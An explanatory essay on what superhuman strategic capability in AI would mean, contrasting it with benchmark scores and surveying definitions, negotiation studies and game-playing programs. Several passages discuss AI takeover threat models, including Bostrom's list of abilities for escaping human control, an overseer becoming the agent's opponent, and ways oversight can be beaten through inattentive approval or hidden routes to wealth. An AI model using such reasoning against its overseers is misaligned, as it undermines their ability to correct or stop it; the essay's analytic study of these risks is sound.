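# Superhuman strategic capability in AI, and how it differs from benchmark capability

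## What benchmarks measure, and what makes a problem strategic

Strategic capability is skill at reaching a goal when the result depends on what other agents do, and those agents may adapt or resist. An agent is anything that chooses actions in pursuit of a goal, such as a person, a company, or an AI system that works through many steps on its own. An opponent is an agent whose aims conflict at least partly with those of the agent who is acting. An AI system would have superhuman strategic capability if it could reach goals against the resistance of people and organisations more reliably than any human rival could.

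AI developers mostly report benchmark capability, which is how well a system does on a fixed set of tasks that have checkable answers and do not react to the system. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, perform at superhuman levels on so many benchmarks that some researchers worry about running out of difficult tasks, according to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026). Researchers also tend to report a benchmark result as if it were the capability itself, for example by describing a high score on mathematics problems as "mathematical reasoning".

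Contract work shows the difference between benchmark and strategic capability. Suppose a software supplier wants a clause that limits how much it must pay if its product fails. Drafting the clause is a writing task, and lawyers broadly agree on what a sound one contains. Negotiating it with a customer who wants no limit is a strategic problem, because the customer will read the draft, guess at the supplier's reasons and respond.

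### How a benchmark produces a score

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) describes a benchmark as a task and a metric that together stand for some phenomenon of interest. Its simplest example is GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems. The phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is to answer the word problems, and the metric is exact match, which checks whether the model's number equals the one in the answer key. Of the 445 benchmarks reviewed in the paper, 81.3% used exact matching for at least part of the scoring.

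beSpacific's *Benchmarking Humans and AI in Contract Drafting* quotes an industry report that says there is rarely a single correct draft of a contract, only one that suits its purpose. People who build drafting benchmarks therefore have to turn lawyers' shared sense of quality into numbers.

Narayanan and Singh (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy and Surface Fluency*, show one way to do it. They combined 22 types of clause, 34 ways a clause can go wrong, and three settings (a business contracting with another business, a consumer or a government), and turned each combination into a prompt. Four models answered every prompt, producing roughly 8,900 clauses. Three language models then rated each clause on nine dimensions, including legal soundness, completeness and the allocation of risk, from 1 (ready for use) to 5 (void, illegal or likely to lead to a lawsuit). These judges ranked one another's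 assessments without knowing which judge had produced each one, and the top-ranked assessment became the final one. Human reviewers were to check about a tenth of the output.

The last step turns nine ratings into one. Most benchmarks would take an average, but Narayanan and Singh take the worst rating:

$$R_{final}(x) = \max_{d \in D} s_d(x)$$

Here *x* is the clause, *D* is the set of dimensions and *s* is the severity rating on each. Suppose a model writes a liability clause that earns a 1 on eight dimensions and a 4 on risk allocation, because it caps the supplier's liability at the fees paid and omits the usual exceptions for fraud and breach of confidentiality. The average of 1.33 would suggest an excellent clause, but the maximum of 4 is the better guide for anyone about to sign the contract.

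On this scoring, GPT-5.4 Nano came first, with 42.6% of its clauses ready for use. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite came last with 9.3%, even though it was also one of the three judges. All four are small, cheap models, so these figures don't show how well the best AI can draft. LawNext's *AI tools match or exceed human lawyers in contract drafting benchmark study* (2025) reports an earlier comparison that included stronger models. The best AI tool produced a reliable first draft in 73.3% of cases, compared with 70% for the best human lawyer and 56.7% for the lawyers as a group. There were thirty tasks, so if the best tool and the best lawyer each did all of them, the tool produced only one more reliable draft.

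These results are useful to a firm that needs first drafts, but nothing in the test responds to the model while it works. Narayanan and Singh wrote their prompts in advance, and the judges read finished text. One of the nine dimensions covers stability under "adversarial stressors", but the stressors don't adapt to what the model writes, and no opposing party revises the clauses it drafts.

The bar exam is the standard example of why not to read too much into scores. GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, reportedly scored in the top 10% on it. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* that this reveals very little about the model's ability to practise law, because the exam overweights memorised knowledge and underweights skills that are hard to test in a standard format. Their objection concerns construct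 validity, which is whether a test measures what it is said to measure. They add that the easier a task is to benchmark, the less it tends to resemble professional work. Consistent with this, fewer than 10% of the benchmarks in Bean and colleagues' review used complete real-world tasks.

### When the right move depends on someone else

Game theory, the mathematical study of interacting choices, starts by distinguishing between acting on a passive world and acting among agents who try to anticipate the action. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* illustrates the difference with a river crossed by three bridges. The first bridge is safe, the second carries a 10% chance of death from falling rocks, and the third carries a 20% chance of death from cobras. A traveller needs only these figures to choose the safe bridge.

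The choice changes if the traveller is a fugitive and an armed pursuer can wait at one bridge on the far bank. The pursuer will expect the fugitive to take the safe bridge because it is the obvious choice, which makes the bridge with the rocks look better. But the pursuer can follow that reasoning too, which makes the bridge with the cobras look better, and the pursuer can follow that as well. No chain of reasoning can settle which bridge to take, because any good reason for the fugitive to choose a bridge is also a reason for the pursuer to wait there.

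The fugitive should choose a bridge at random, with the right odds. If the pursuer does not care whether a bullet, a rock or a snake does the killing, the probability of using a bridge multiplied by its chance of a safe crossing should be the same for all three, so that the pursuer gains nothing by favouring one. The fugitive should therefore take the safe bridge about 30% of the time, the one with rocks 33% and the one with cobras 37%, which gives roughly a 60% chance of survival wherever the pursuer waits. This strategy uses the most dangerous bridge most often, so it would be marked wrong under an answer key that read "safe bridge". But a fugitive trained on that key would take the safe bridge every time, and would be killed there once the pursuer learned to expect it.

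Contract negotiation has the same structure but is more complicated. Suppose the supplier will not sell for less than £80,000 and the customer will not pay more than £120,000. Any price in between leaves both better off, and they compete over how to divide the £40,000 between their limits. At £110,000, the supplier gets three quarters of it. Each side has its own aim, conceals its limit, and learns from how the other behaves. If the supplier drops a demand as soon as the customer objects, the customer learns to object to the rest.

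This can reverse the assessment of a draft. Narayanan and Singh's method counts the missing exceptions for fraud and confidentiality as a defect, which is surely right for a final text. In an opening offer, a negotiator might leave them out deliberately, to have something to concede later. The result depends on the customer, who may trade for the exceptions or may decide that the supplier is not serious and call a competitor.

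Negotiation is correspondingly hard to score because, as Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) note in *TERMS-Bench*, it has "no intrinsic verifier", unlike mathematics or code. Evaluators can confirm that a deal was signed, but the deal may still be terrible. Zhang and colleagues therefore programmed the other party, a simulated buyer or seller with a price limit, a degree of urgency and a stance (conciliatory, neutral or aggressive). The evaluators can see all of these, but the model under test has to infer them from offers and messages. Nearly all the leading models closed deals when a deal was possible, but they differed in how much of the available value they won, which a count of agreements would have missed.

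Zhang and colleagues got a clean measurement by giving every model the same simulated party, which can respond to offers within a negotiation but does not change its policy between negotiations. The customer's lawyers, however, would remember the first contract when negotiating a second with the same supplier. A test can get closer to that by using people. In *PieArena* (Zhu and Cui, 2026), trained business students negotiated with a leading AI agent, which did as well as the students or better. But students in a classroom exercise have little time or reason to study how the agent bargains.

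### The overseer as an opponent

Suppose the supplier hands its contract negotiations to an AI agent. The customer's lawyers are the agent's opponents from the start. The agent also has an overseer, meaning the people, organisations and tools that watch an AI system and can correct, restrict or stop it. Here the overseer consists of the supplier's managers and lawyers, and the software that logs what the agent sends. The overseer and the agent are on the same side as long as the agent pursues the goals the supplier gave it, but they become opponents if the agent's behaviour comes to serve some other goal.

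The overseer writes the rules that the agent and any ordinary opponent play under. It decides what the agent may sign, which files it can open and how much money it can commit. It can also switch the agent off and end its part in every deal, whereas a customer can walk away from one deal. The overseer can learn from failures too. After one bad contract, the managers can add a check that applies to the next thousand, and the agent may not know the check exists.

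In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor list many of the tools an overseer can use. Auditing examines a system before or during its use, and monitoring flags unexpected behaviour. Fail-safes return a malfunctioning system to a safe state, and circuit breakers halt a system when it crosses a set threshold. The rule of "least privilege" gives each system only the access its task requires.

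Oversight also rarely depends on one person. AI Impacts' *Coordinated human action as example of superhuman intelligence* finds, from a preliminary look at the evidence, that groups often outperform individuals of similar average ability in head-to-head competition. An agent that got a bad clause past one tired lawyer would still face the company's other lawyers, an audit next quarter and the company's power to revoke its access.

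The overseer can still be beaten. It learns only from failures that it notices and that leave it able to respond. Its attention is also limited, and Narayanan and Kapoor themselves warn that a human who must approve every action tends to start approving them without scrutiny.

### Five parts of strategic capability

Strategic skill covers several abilities, and a system could have some without the others.

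- Planning against opponents is choosing moves in the light of the other side's likely replies, and revising the plan when the replies come as a surprise.
- Long-range judgement is forecasting how a situation will develop over months or years, and committing resources on the strength of the forecast.
- Persuasion is getting people, through communication, to believe or do things that they otherwise would not.
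- Deception is gaining an advantage by creating false beliefs in others or by concealing aims and actions from them.
- Exploiting gaps in rules means finding conduct that a contract, law or procedure allows, or fails to catch, and that defeats its purpose.

The first three overlap heavily with a list in *Not all capabilities will be created equal*, an essay on which abilities would make AI agents dangerous. The essay lists modelling and predicting people and groups, social skills ranging from persuasion to coalition building, and robust planning over years. It counts manipulation as a social skill and has no separate entry for loopholes. Loopholes deserve their own entry when the opponent is an overseer, because overseers govern largely by rules.

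### Why the distinction matters

People who disagree about the dangers of AI often disagree about these abilities. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI capabilities will probably keep growing without limit, but they predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people, especially teams with simple automated tools, at forecasting geopolitical events or at persuading people to act against their own interest. If they are right, controlling AI becomes a much easier problem, and benchmark records alone are no cause for alarm. A published reply, *AI is not normal technology*, predicts that the evidence will go against both claims.

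Others think that strategic superiority will arrive as a by-product of general progress. This is trivially true in the sense that a system better than every human at everything is also better at strategy. *Not all capabilities will be created equal* argues that strategic superiority could come before superiority at everything else. For example, an agent doesn't need to be able to physically solve a Rubik's Cube if it can pay or persuade someone who can.

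The bargaining experiments so far offer some support to both camps. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) reports that in simulated supply-contract talks, more capable models realised more of the available value and more reliably avoided contracts that left them worse off. *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) reports that larger models did not necessarily bargain better. After training on negotiation, a model with 30 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model, a rough measure of its size) beat models with up to a trillion. The two results are compatible, because size is a poor proxy for general ability and the small model had practised the game it was tested on. The results in Allen and McDonald's *How Well Can AI Do Strategy?* (2026) are harder to reconcile with the by-product view. In their business simulation, better scores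 on other benchmarks accompanied better strategy only up to a point, and the leading models of mid-to-late 2025 did worse than lighter models from earlier that year.

If targeted training matters as much as the small negotiator's win suggests, general benchmarks could overstate or understate how well a model bargains. A model with record scores might bargain poorly, and a developer could build a very strong negotiator that gets ordinary scores on every standard test.

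## Definitions of superhuman strategic capability

If a system can bargain brilliantly and still get ordinary test scores, people need another way to decide whether it is a superhuman strategist. Writers on AI risk have proposed several definitions, but they disagree most about whether an agent's money, access and position count as part of its capability. Two imaginary AI systems illustrate the disagreement.

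One hypothetical AI system makes better plans than any human strategist, but it runs on a single laptop with no internet connection, owns nothing, and can only display text to a technician who visits once a week. Another makes plans about as good as an average middle manager's, but it controls £10 billion, several thousand employees and a large company's computer systems. Intuitively, the first system is the better strategist, although the second is more powerful. A good definition should account for both judgements.

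### Strategic skill as a "superpower"

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom listed six "cognitive superpowers" that would help an AI take control of the world. *Superintelligence 8*, a reading group's summary of the chapter, gives the uses of each.

| Superpower | What an AI could use it for |
|---|---|
| Intelligence amplification | Making itself more intelligent |
| Strategizing | Reaching distant goals and overcoming opposition |
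| Social manipulation | Winning support, steering people's decisions, escaping human control |
| Hacking | Stealing hardware, money and infrastructure, escaping human control |
| Technology research | Creating military force, surveillance or space transport |
| Economic productivity | Earning money to spend on a takeover |

Strategizing is the category closest to strategic capability. *Superintelligence Safety* (2019) paraphrases its skills as strategic planning, forecasting, and analysis that improves the chances of reaching distant goals. These include planning against opponents and long-range judgement. Persuasion and much of deception fall under social manipulation, and the list has no separate category for finding gaps in laws and contracts.

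Bostrom counts a skill as a superpower only if it substantially exceeds the combined capabilities of the rest of global civilisation. An AI that could out-plan any single government or company, but not all of them combined, would not qualify.

The penniless planner could in principle meet this standard, because planning and forecasting are mental work, but the wealthy planner couldn't, whatever its budget. Bostrom used a separate term, "decisive strategic advantage", for the position of an agent that could take over the world. *Don't Fear the Reaper* (Benthall, 2017) reports his definition as a technological lead big enough "to achieve complete world domination". *Critique of Superintelligence Part 1* likewise reconstructs Bostrom's case with one premise that superintelligence will arrive and another that it will gain a decisive advantage, so a reader can accept the first and doubt the second.

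Benthall objects that Bostrom never defines intelligence in a quantifiable way. Strategizing has the same problem. There is no unit for adding up the planning ability of every organisation on Earth, so nobody could check whether an AI exceeded the total.

Another of Benthall's arguments casts doubt on whether the penniless planner could exist at all. He treats skills such as social manipulation as partly a matter of prediction, and he models prediction with Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence:

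$$P(H \mid D) = \frac{P(D \mid H)\,P(H)}{P(D)}$$

Here *H* is a hypothesis and *D* is the data. *P(H)* is the probability of the hypothesis before the data arrive, and *P(H | D)* is its probability afterwards. Take a supplier who thinks a customer's price limit is equally likely to be £100,000 or £120,000. The supplier asks for £110,000 and the customer refuses. A customer with the lower limit would always refuse. Suppose one with the higher limit would refuse 60% of the time, as a bluff. The refusal then lowers the probability of the higher limit from 50% to 0.3/0.8, or 37.5%. A supplier who couldn't make an offer would stay at 50%, however well they reasoned.

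Benthall lists four ways to predict better: calculating more accurately, calculating faster, starting from better prior beliefs, and getting better data. Accuracy can't go beyond perfect calculation, and hardware limits speed. A system can't reason its way to better priors, because priors are what it believes before it sees the evidence. The remaining way is to get better data, which requires access to the world. A planner without that access would know little about what its opponents were doing now, even if its training had taught it a great deal about people in general. So some of what looks like pure strategic skill depends on access to the world.

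### Counting the agent's position

Ben Weinstein-Raun includes access in his definition. In *Not all capabilities will be created equal*, he proposes that people worried about AI should watch for "strategically superhuman" agents, meaning AI agents that outdo even the best human groups at acting strategically in the real world. He has in mind the skills of world-class chief executives, military officers and statesmen, which include predicting, persuading, planning far ahead, delegating work, acquiring resources and changing plans as circumstances change. He expects existential risk from AI to begin no earlier than when AI reaches human-level performance at acting strategically.

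Weinstein-Raun calls these skills "situated", meaning they depend on an agent's resources, access and position as well as its reasoning. A commenter objected that the existence of a small agent on a laptop, without much money, wouldn't mean that humanity had lost. Weinstein-Raun replied that such an agent is strategically superhuman only if it has the resources to rival the most capable human groups. He added that an AI inside a perfectly sealed simulation has no strategic power because it can't affect the outside world.

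So the penniless planner fails this test, but the result for the wealthy planner is unclear. Suppose it spends £300 million to win a market that a good strategist could have won for £30 million. It has still won, and it would probably beat a group of brilliant humans who had no money. If success is the measure, a planner can appear skilled because it is wealthy. But if the human groups have their own resources, the result depends on how rich they are, and the planner would lose to any large state.

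Weinstein-Raun admits that his concept is as vague as "artificial general intelligence" and the other common milestones, but he thinks it comes closer to describing the central problem. For people overseeing an AI agent, it does. A company's managers need to know what their agent could do with the resources and access it has, and cutting its budget or closing its accounts makes it less capable in that sense. The definition is less useful for comparing two models, because the same model could be superhuman in one deployment and harmless in another.

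### Plans that nobody can improve

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, instead uses the idea of instrumental efficiency. An agent is instrumentally efficient relative to an observer if the observer can't name a plan that would serve the agent's goals better than the one it chose. Modern chess engines are instrumentally efficient relative to amateurs, so an amateur who thinks the engine has missed a better move should usually conclude that the mistake is their own.

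This test compares the plan with the other options the agent had. The penniless planner passes, even if its best option is to give the technician good advice and wait. The wealthy planner fails once a consultant points out the £30 million route into the market, even if its money makes its own plan succeed.

An efficient machine isn't necessarily better than humans, though. A careful ten-year-old can play noughts and crosses perfectly, so a machine whose moves no human can improve on is still no better at the game than the child. The choice of observer also matters, because a beginner can't improve on a club player's chess moves. Efficiency can be evidence of superhuman skill only if the observers include the best human strategists and the problem is hard enough that they could do worse than the machine.

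The test is hard to apply to real strategy, partly because a bad result doesn't prove that a better plan was available. The fugitive who picks a bridge at random, with the right odds, may still meet the pursuer there. Observers also need to know what the agent is trying to achieve. If the supplier's negotiating agent concedes a clause too easily, its managers may see a better plan for getting a cheap contract, but the agent was inefficient only if that was its goal.

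### Being aware of one's position

Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, uses a much less demanding concept called strategic awareness. An AI system has strategic awareness if it plans with a model of the world that represents, with reasonable accuracy, the effects of gaining or keeping power over people and the environment. Roughly, the system should be able to use this model to answer questions such as "what would happen if I had access to more computing power" about as well as humans can.

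AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human players of the board game Go, doesn't qualify, because it models only the game. A language model that could answer such questions in an essay wouldn't qualify either, unless it used the answers to make its own plans.

Being aware of one's position takes much less ability than improving it. A new clerk in a large company knows that running the company would bring influence and that a manager could fire the clerk tomorrow, but this doesn't make the clerk a match for the board of directors. Both imaginary planners could have strategic awareness, so it doesn't distinguish them.

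Carlsmith covers superiority under a separate property, "advanced capabilities". A system has these if it outperforms the best humans on some set of tasks that bring significant power in today's world when done at an advanced level. His examples include business, military and political strategy, persuasion, hacking, scientific research and engineering. The penniless planner qualifies because of its skill at strategy. Carlsmith doesn't require a system to have any particular opportunities to act, and even one that can only answer questions may count as an agent for him. The wealthy planner doesn't qualify, but a system that is superb at engineering and has no strategic talent might, so this isn't a definition of strategic superiority either.

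Carlsmith deliberately made the condition loose so that any dangerous system would have to meet it, even if some harmless ones did too. He doubts that any capability threshold is both necessary and sufficient for danger. He also notes that changes in society and technology change which tasks bring power.

Awareness still matters to an overseer because an AI system without it could be an excellent planner in a narrow area and have no reason to resist correction. Its model of the world would not connect being switched off with failing to reach its goal.

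### Intelligence or power

Narayanan and Kapoor object to centring the discussion on intelligence. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* quotes their argument that intelligence has no clear definition, especially for comparisons between species, and can't be measured on a one-dimensional scale. They think power is what matters, and define it as the ability to modify one's environment.

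The history of animals gives them some support. Bostrom argued that a comparatively small increase in brain size and complexity brought humans a spectacular gain in power. The computer scientist Ernest Davis replied, in a review that *Superintelligence 8* quotes, that the much larger increase before humans appeared had no such effect. Carlsmith, who is more worried about AI than Davis, similarly points out that chimpanzees are far more intelligent than mice but have never controlled the fate of mice.

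Scott Alexander, who wrote the reply for AI Futures Project, answered the point about scales by citing a satire, *On the Impossibility of Supersized Machines* (Garfinkel, Brundage and colleagues, 2017). It gives seven mock proofs that no machine could be larger than a human. One is that "human-level largeness" is meaningless, because it could refer to height, volume, weight or even the logarithm of girth times height squared. According to this proof, any machine will be larger than humans on some measures and smaller on others, so it makes no sense to talk about larger-than-human machines.

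Alexander adds that it is hard to say whether a snake 40 feet long and six inches wide is larger than a person, but one can still say that a jumbo jet is. Similarly, he sees no meaningful answer to whether Mozart was smarter than Einstein, but he is sure that Mozart was smarter than a tree shrew.

The reply refutes the claim that comparison requires a single scale. If one negotiator scores 9 for planning, 8 for persuasion and 9 for judgement, and another scores 6, 5 and 7, the first ranks higher under every positive weighting, so nobody has to agree on the weights. If the first negotiator's persuasion score drops to 3, the ranking depends on the weights. The first still leads by 21 to 18 with equal weights, but the second leads by 28 to 27 if persuasion counts three times as much as each of the other abilities.

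An AI that was better than any human at every part of strategy would be a better strategist than any human, even if there is no single correct scale of strategic ability. If an AI plans superbly but persuades badly, calling it superhuman or subhuman overall means little until someone specifies the contest.

Alexander's examples don't address the point about power. The planner with no money could be as far above humans as Mozart was above a tree shrew and still be confined to a laptop. Carlsmith avoids the confusion by using "intelligence" to mean abilities such as planning, learning and communicating, rather than success in achieving objectives.

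But an agent's current power alone is a poor guide to what will happen next, because skill affects how quickly that power grows or shrinks. Suppose the penniless planner got access to £1,000 and increased it by 10% every month, which would be an astonishing record. It would still take about 14 years to reach the wealthy planner's £10 billion. An overseer would have plenty of time to notice, unless the planner found a faster route, such as persuading someone rich to act on its behalf. So an overseer has good reason to watch both skill and starting position.

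Keeping power can take strategic skill as well. In the discussion under *Superintelligence 8*, one commenter worried that a trading AI might gather a significant share of the world's wealth. Another replied that people would permanently shut the stock markets before they tolerated one actor becoming that dominant. If so, the AI's fortune would last only until other people changed the rules, and keeping it would require anticipating their response.

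### Whom the system has to beat

"Superhuman" also needs a comparison class, meaning the people a system must outperform to count as superhuman. Bostrom compares the system with the rest of civilisation combined, Weinstein-Raun with the best groups of humans, and Carlsmith with the best humans at the relevant tasks. Carlsmith adds that the most powerful human actors have always been groups with technology, such as countries and corporations, and that AI agents could form groups and use technology too.

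The computer scientists Barak and Edelman argue in *AI will change the world, but won't take it over* that an AI system trying to take control would face humans with AI of their own. They distinguish two kinds of AI by their goals. Short-term AI produces work that people can evaluate on its merits, such as a bridge design or a piece of software. Long-term AI pursues strategies over years, which nobody can judge with confidence before trying them. The system trying to take control would be long-term AI, and the people it faced would have powerful short-term AI.

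One thought experiment compares two competing firms. A human chief executive runs the first with AI engineers and advisers, and AI runs all of the second. An AI adviser might recommend selling a product at a loss to gain market share, and the human executive can follow that reasoning and check whether market share rises. An AI chief executive might instead choose a strategy that, like a queen sacrifice in chess, makes sense only after working through an enormous tree of moves and replies, so the board would have to trust the AI blindly.

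Barak and Edelman expect the all-AI firm to have little advantage, if any, partly because they think superior analysis helps less the further ahead one has to look. They also point out that checking an answer is often easier than finding it. Quantum mechanics took several scientific revolutions to discover, but undergraduates now learn it even though their brains are no better than those of the ancient Greeks. Human executives might similarly use plans they could never have devised.

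The distinction between short-term and long-term work is the weak point. One commenter on the essay observed that science needs long-range plans too. The mathematician Richard Hamilton outlined a way to prove the Poincaré conjecture, a famous problem about three-dimensional shapes, long before Grigori Perelman completed the proof. If the most useful research AI must plan as Hamilton did, people may not be able to get strong tools that have only short-term goals.

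In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor similarly count people's mastery of tools, including AI, as part of human ability. Progress in AI can therefore improve both sides of the comparison between humans and AI. They were replying to Alexander, who had argued that evolution gave humans no reason to be as good as possible at forecasting or persuasion. They say he misread them, because they never thought that biology set the limits of human ability.

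Garfinkel and colleagues had already made fun of this sort of argument. They also gave a mock proof that no machine can be larger than the same machine together with a human. This is trivially true of size, but adding a human to a machine's strategic work might help, do nothing or do harm. Barak and Edelman report that teams of humans and chess engines consistently beat engines alone during the 1990s and 2000s. No major tournament for such teams seems to have taken place since AlphaZero, a much stronger program, arrived, presumably because the humans no longer had anything to add.

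If the humans being compared with an AI can use AI tools, the standard for comparison also changes over time. A commenter on Weinstein-Raun's essay worried that an AI might then never count as superhuman, however powerful it became, because each advance would strengthen the humans too. A reply pointed out that human strategic capacity changes anyway, as when the invention of crowdfunding made new kinds of coordination possible.

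Weinstein-Raun accepts that people might in principle stay ahead of AI in this way, but he doesn't rely on it, because AI systems could adopt many of the same improvements. A better forecasting tool, for example, would help the AI as much as its overseers. He names brain-computer interfaces as one exception, since an AI has no brain.

### A working definition

The two planners show why skill and position need separate measurements. Write *W(a, r, o)* for the probability that an agent *a*, starting with resources *r*, reaches a given goal against opponents *o* who can adapt. Resources include money, computing power, access and official authority. With *H* as the comparison class, an AI system has superhuman strategic capability for that goal if

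$$W(\text{AI}, r, o) > \max_{h \in H} W(h, r, o)$$

An AI has superhuman strategic capability if, from the same starting position and against the same opponents, it would succeed more often than the best member of a comparison class. From here on, the default class is the best human teams, using the AI tools available to them at the time other than the system being assessed. If a team could use that system, it could match the system's performance by following its advice, so the system could never outperform the team.

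When an AI and a human team are compared with equal resources, spending on computing should count. If a developer runs thousands of copies of a system to work on a plan, the human team should get the same budget for staff and tools. The result may also depend on the starting position. An AI might do better than the human team with £10 million to spend, but worse when success depends on personal connections.

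Situated strategic capability is the same measure, taken with the resources an agent actually has. The penniless planner has superhuman strategic capability but very little situated capability, while the wealthy planner has only ordinary skill but may have a lot of situated capability. Whether an AI could defeat a particular overseer depends on the AI's situated capability against that overseer, including the overseer's staff, tools and authority.

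By this standard, the agent in Zhu and Cui's experiment hasn't shown superhuman capability, because it was competitive with business students, who are not the best negotiating teams.

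## Planning against opponents who adapt

In several board and card games, AI systems have beaten the best human players in the world, who are a higher standard than business students. Games make the comparison easy because both sides start with equal resources, nobody disputes who won, and the human experts have often spent decades learning to beat one another. Game-playing programs are therefore the best evidence so far that a machine can plan better than people who are trying to stop it, and they also show how such a machine can fail.

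### How an agent plans a move

An agent planning against an opponent first needs a model of which moves each side can make and where they lead. It then searches ahead through its own moves, the likely replies, and its answers to those replies. It uses the results to choose a policy, which is a rule that gives a move, or sometimes probabilities over several moves, for each situation. After the opponent moves, the agent revises its beliefs about the opponent and plans again.

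The contract negotiation is a small example. The supplier, which will not sell for less than £80,000, can open at £115,000 or £105,000. Suppose that if it opens at £115,000, the customer will either accept, which leaves the supplier £35,000 above its limit, or call a competitor, which leaves it with nothing. If it opens at £105,000, the customer will either accept, for a gain of £25,000, or bargain the price down to £95,000, for a gain of £15,000.

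If the supplier plans for the worst reply, it opens at £105,000, because the worst outcome is then £15,000 rather than nothing. If it thinks the customer has a 70% chance of accepting either price, it opens at £115,000, which is worth £24,500 on average, compared with £22,000 for the lower opening. Planning for the worst reply earns less than acting on a correct prediction, but it limits the loss when the prediction is wrong.

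Most games have far too many continuations to check one by one. KataGo, a program that plays the board game Go, uses a neural network to narrow them down (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022, *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*). For any position, the network gives a probability for each possible next move and an estimate of the chance of winning. KataGo uses both to build a tree of continuations, adding one position at a time and mostly exploring the promising branches. Each step of this search is called a "visit". With about 4,000 visits per move, KataGo is far stronger than the best humans.

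KataGo learned by playing against itself. Training adjusted its network so that its first guesses better matched the moves the search selected, and its predicted results the actual ones. The next search started from better guesses.

The search also needs a model of the opponent, and KataGo uses itself. On the opponent's turns, the search considers the moves that KataGo would favour. This model is exactly right against a copy of KataGo and close enough against a professional, but it could fail badly against an opponent who plays differently.

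### Strength depends on the opponent

Researchers usually sum up playing strength as an Elo rating, a number computed from wins and losses that predicts how often one player beats another. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Scaling*, rate language models with the standard formula for the score that player A should expect against player B:

$$E_A = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}}$$

Here *R* is each player's rating, and a win counts as 1, a draw as 0.5 and a loss as 0. A player rated 1,200 should score about 0.76 per game against one rated 1,000. After each game, the rating moves towards the result:

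$$R_A' = R_A + K(S_A - E_A)$$

*S* is the actual score, and *K*, which Li and colleagues set to 32, determines the step size. The favourite in this example gains about 8 points for a win and drops about 24 for a loss.

A single number can describe each player's strength only if strength is transitive, meaning that anyone who beats a strong player also beats everyone that player beats. Strength in rock-paper-scissors is not transitive. Suppose a player throws rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each, scoring 1 point for a win and −1 for a loss. Against someone who always throws scissors, the player wins half the time with rock and loses a quarter of the time with paper, for an average gain of 0.25 points a game. Against someone who always throws paper, rock loses half the time and scissors wins a quarter of the time, for an average loss of 0.25. Against someone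 who always throws rock, the player breaks even on average.

How good a player is depends on the opponent, and Elo ratings can hide this. Suppose a tournament has one player who always throws rock, one who always throws paper and one who always throws scissors. Each wins half of their games, so all three finish with about the same rating. The Elo formula then predicts an even contest in every pairing, although one player is certain to win each time.

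Exploitability measures what Elo misses. It is how much the best possible opponent can gain against a given way of playing, beyond what perfect play would concede:

$$\text{exploitability}(\pi) = \max_{\pi'} u(\pi', \pi) - v$$

Here π is the policy being evaluated, and *u(π′, π)* is the average gain of an opponent who plays π′ against it. The last term, *v*, is what the opponent would gain if both sides played perfectly, which is zero in rock-paper-scissors. The best reply to the rock-heavy player is to always throw paper, which gives that player an exploitability of 0.25. Exploitability is 1 for a player who always throws rock and zero for one who throws each option a third of the time.

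The even mixture is a Nash equilibrium strategy. In a Nash equilibrium, no player can do better by changing strategy alone. In a two-player game where one player's gain is the other's loss, an equilibrium strategy guarantees an average result at least as good as the player would get if both sides played perfectly, whoever the opponent is and however much they have learned. But it can win much less than a strategy adapted to the opponent. Against an opponent who always plays scissors, the even mixture only breaks even, while a player who noticed the habit and switched to rock would win every game. In poker, equilibrium strategies gain more from weak opponents, because many of an opponent's mistakes lose money even if nobody tries to exploit them.

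### Games with hidden information

Chess and Go players can see the whole board. In poker, each player has to guess the others' cards and avoid revealing their own, so a good policy needs some randomness, as the fugitive's choice among the three bridges did.

Pluribus, which Carnegie Mellon University built with Facebook in 2019, beat professionals at six-player no-limit Texas hold'em. In one experiment, 13 professionals who had each won more than $1 million at poker played it, five at a time, for 10,000 hands. In another, Darren Elias and Chris Ferguson each played 5,000 hands against five copies of the program, and both lost.

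According to Facebook, Pluribus would have won about $5 a hand in the first experiment if each chip had been worth a dollar. The standard error was about $2.50 even after a statistical correction for luck, so the evidence that Pluribus was better was decent, but the size of its advantage was quite uncertain. Because of luck, it takes many hands to measure skill at poker. *GTO Wizard Benchmark* (Provost, Ilenic and colleagues, 2026) uses the same correction, called AIVAT, and reports that it needs only a tenth as many hands as a plain average to reach the same statistical confidence.

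Pluribus looked several moves ahead and considered different strategies the other players might adopt, according to Science News' *Artificial intelligence has now pretty much conquered poker*. But it did not adjust its play to its particular opponents. The professionals could study it and change their approach, and they still lost. So a planner can beat opponents who adapt without adapting to them, provided they cannot find a weakness in its policy in time.

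Stratego is harder. Each player secretly arranges 40 pieces and tries to capture the other's flag. Players can see where their opponent's pieces are but not what they are. Each player has about 10<sup>66</sup> possible starting arrangements, compared with about a thousand possible pairs of cards in poker. Perolat, de Vylder and colleagues (2022) concluded in *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* that existing search methods would not work for Stratego. Their program, DeepNash, chooses moves using a policy trained towards a Nash equilibrium. It does no search during play and keeps no explicit estimate of the opponent's hidden pieces.

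Ordinary self-play can fail to get there. In matching pennies, two players each show a coin, and one wins if the coins match while the other wins if they differ. If the first player favours heads, the second learns to show tails, the first follows to tails, the second goes back to heads, and training can chase its own tail for ever. DeepNash's method changes the rewards so that straying from a reference policy costs something:

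$$r^i_{new} = r^i - \eta \log\frac{\pi^i(a^i)}{\pi^i_{ref}(a^i)} + \eta \log\frac{\pi^{-i}(a^{-i})}{\pi^{-i}_{ref}(a^{-i})}$$

Player *i* receives the game's reward *r*, minus a penalty for choosing an action *a* more often than the reference policy does, plus the opponent's penalty for doing the same. The constant η scales both penalties. The penalties damp the cycle of each player adapting to the other, so their policies settle at a fixed point. That point becomes the new reference policy, and the process repeats.

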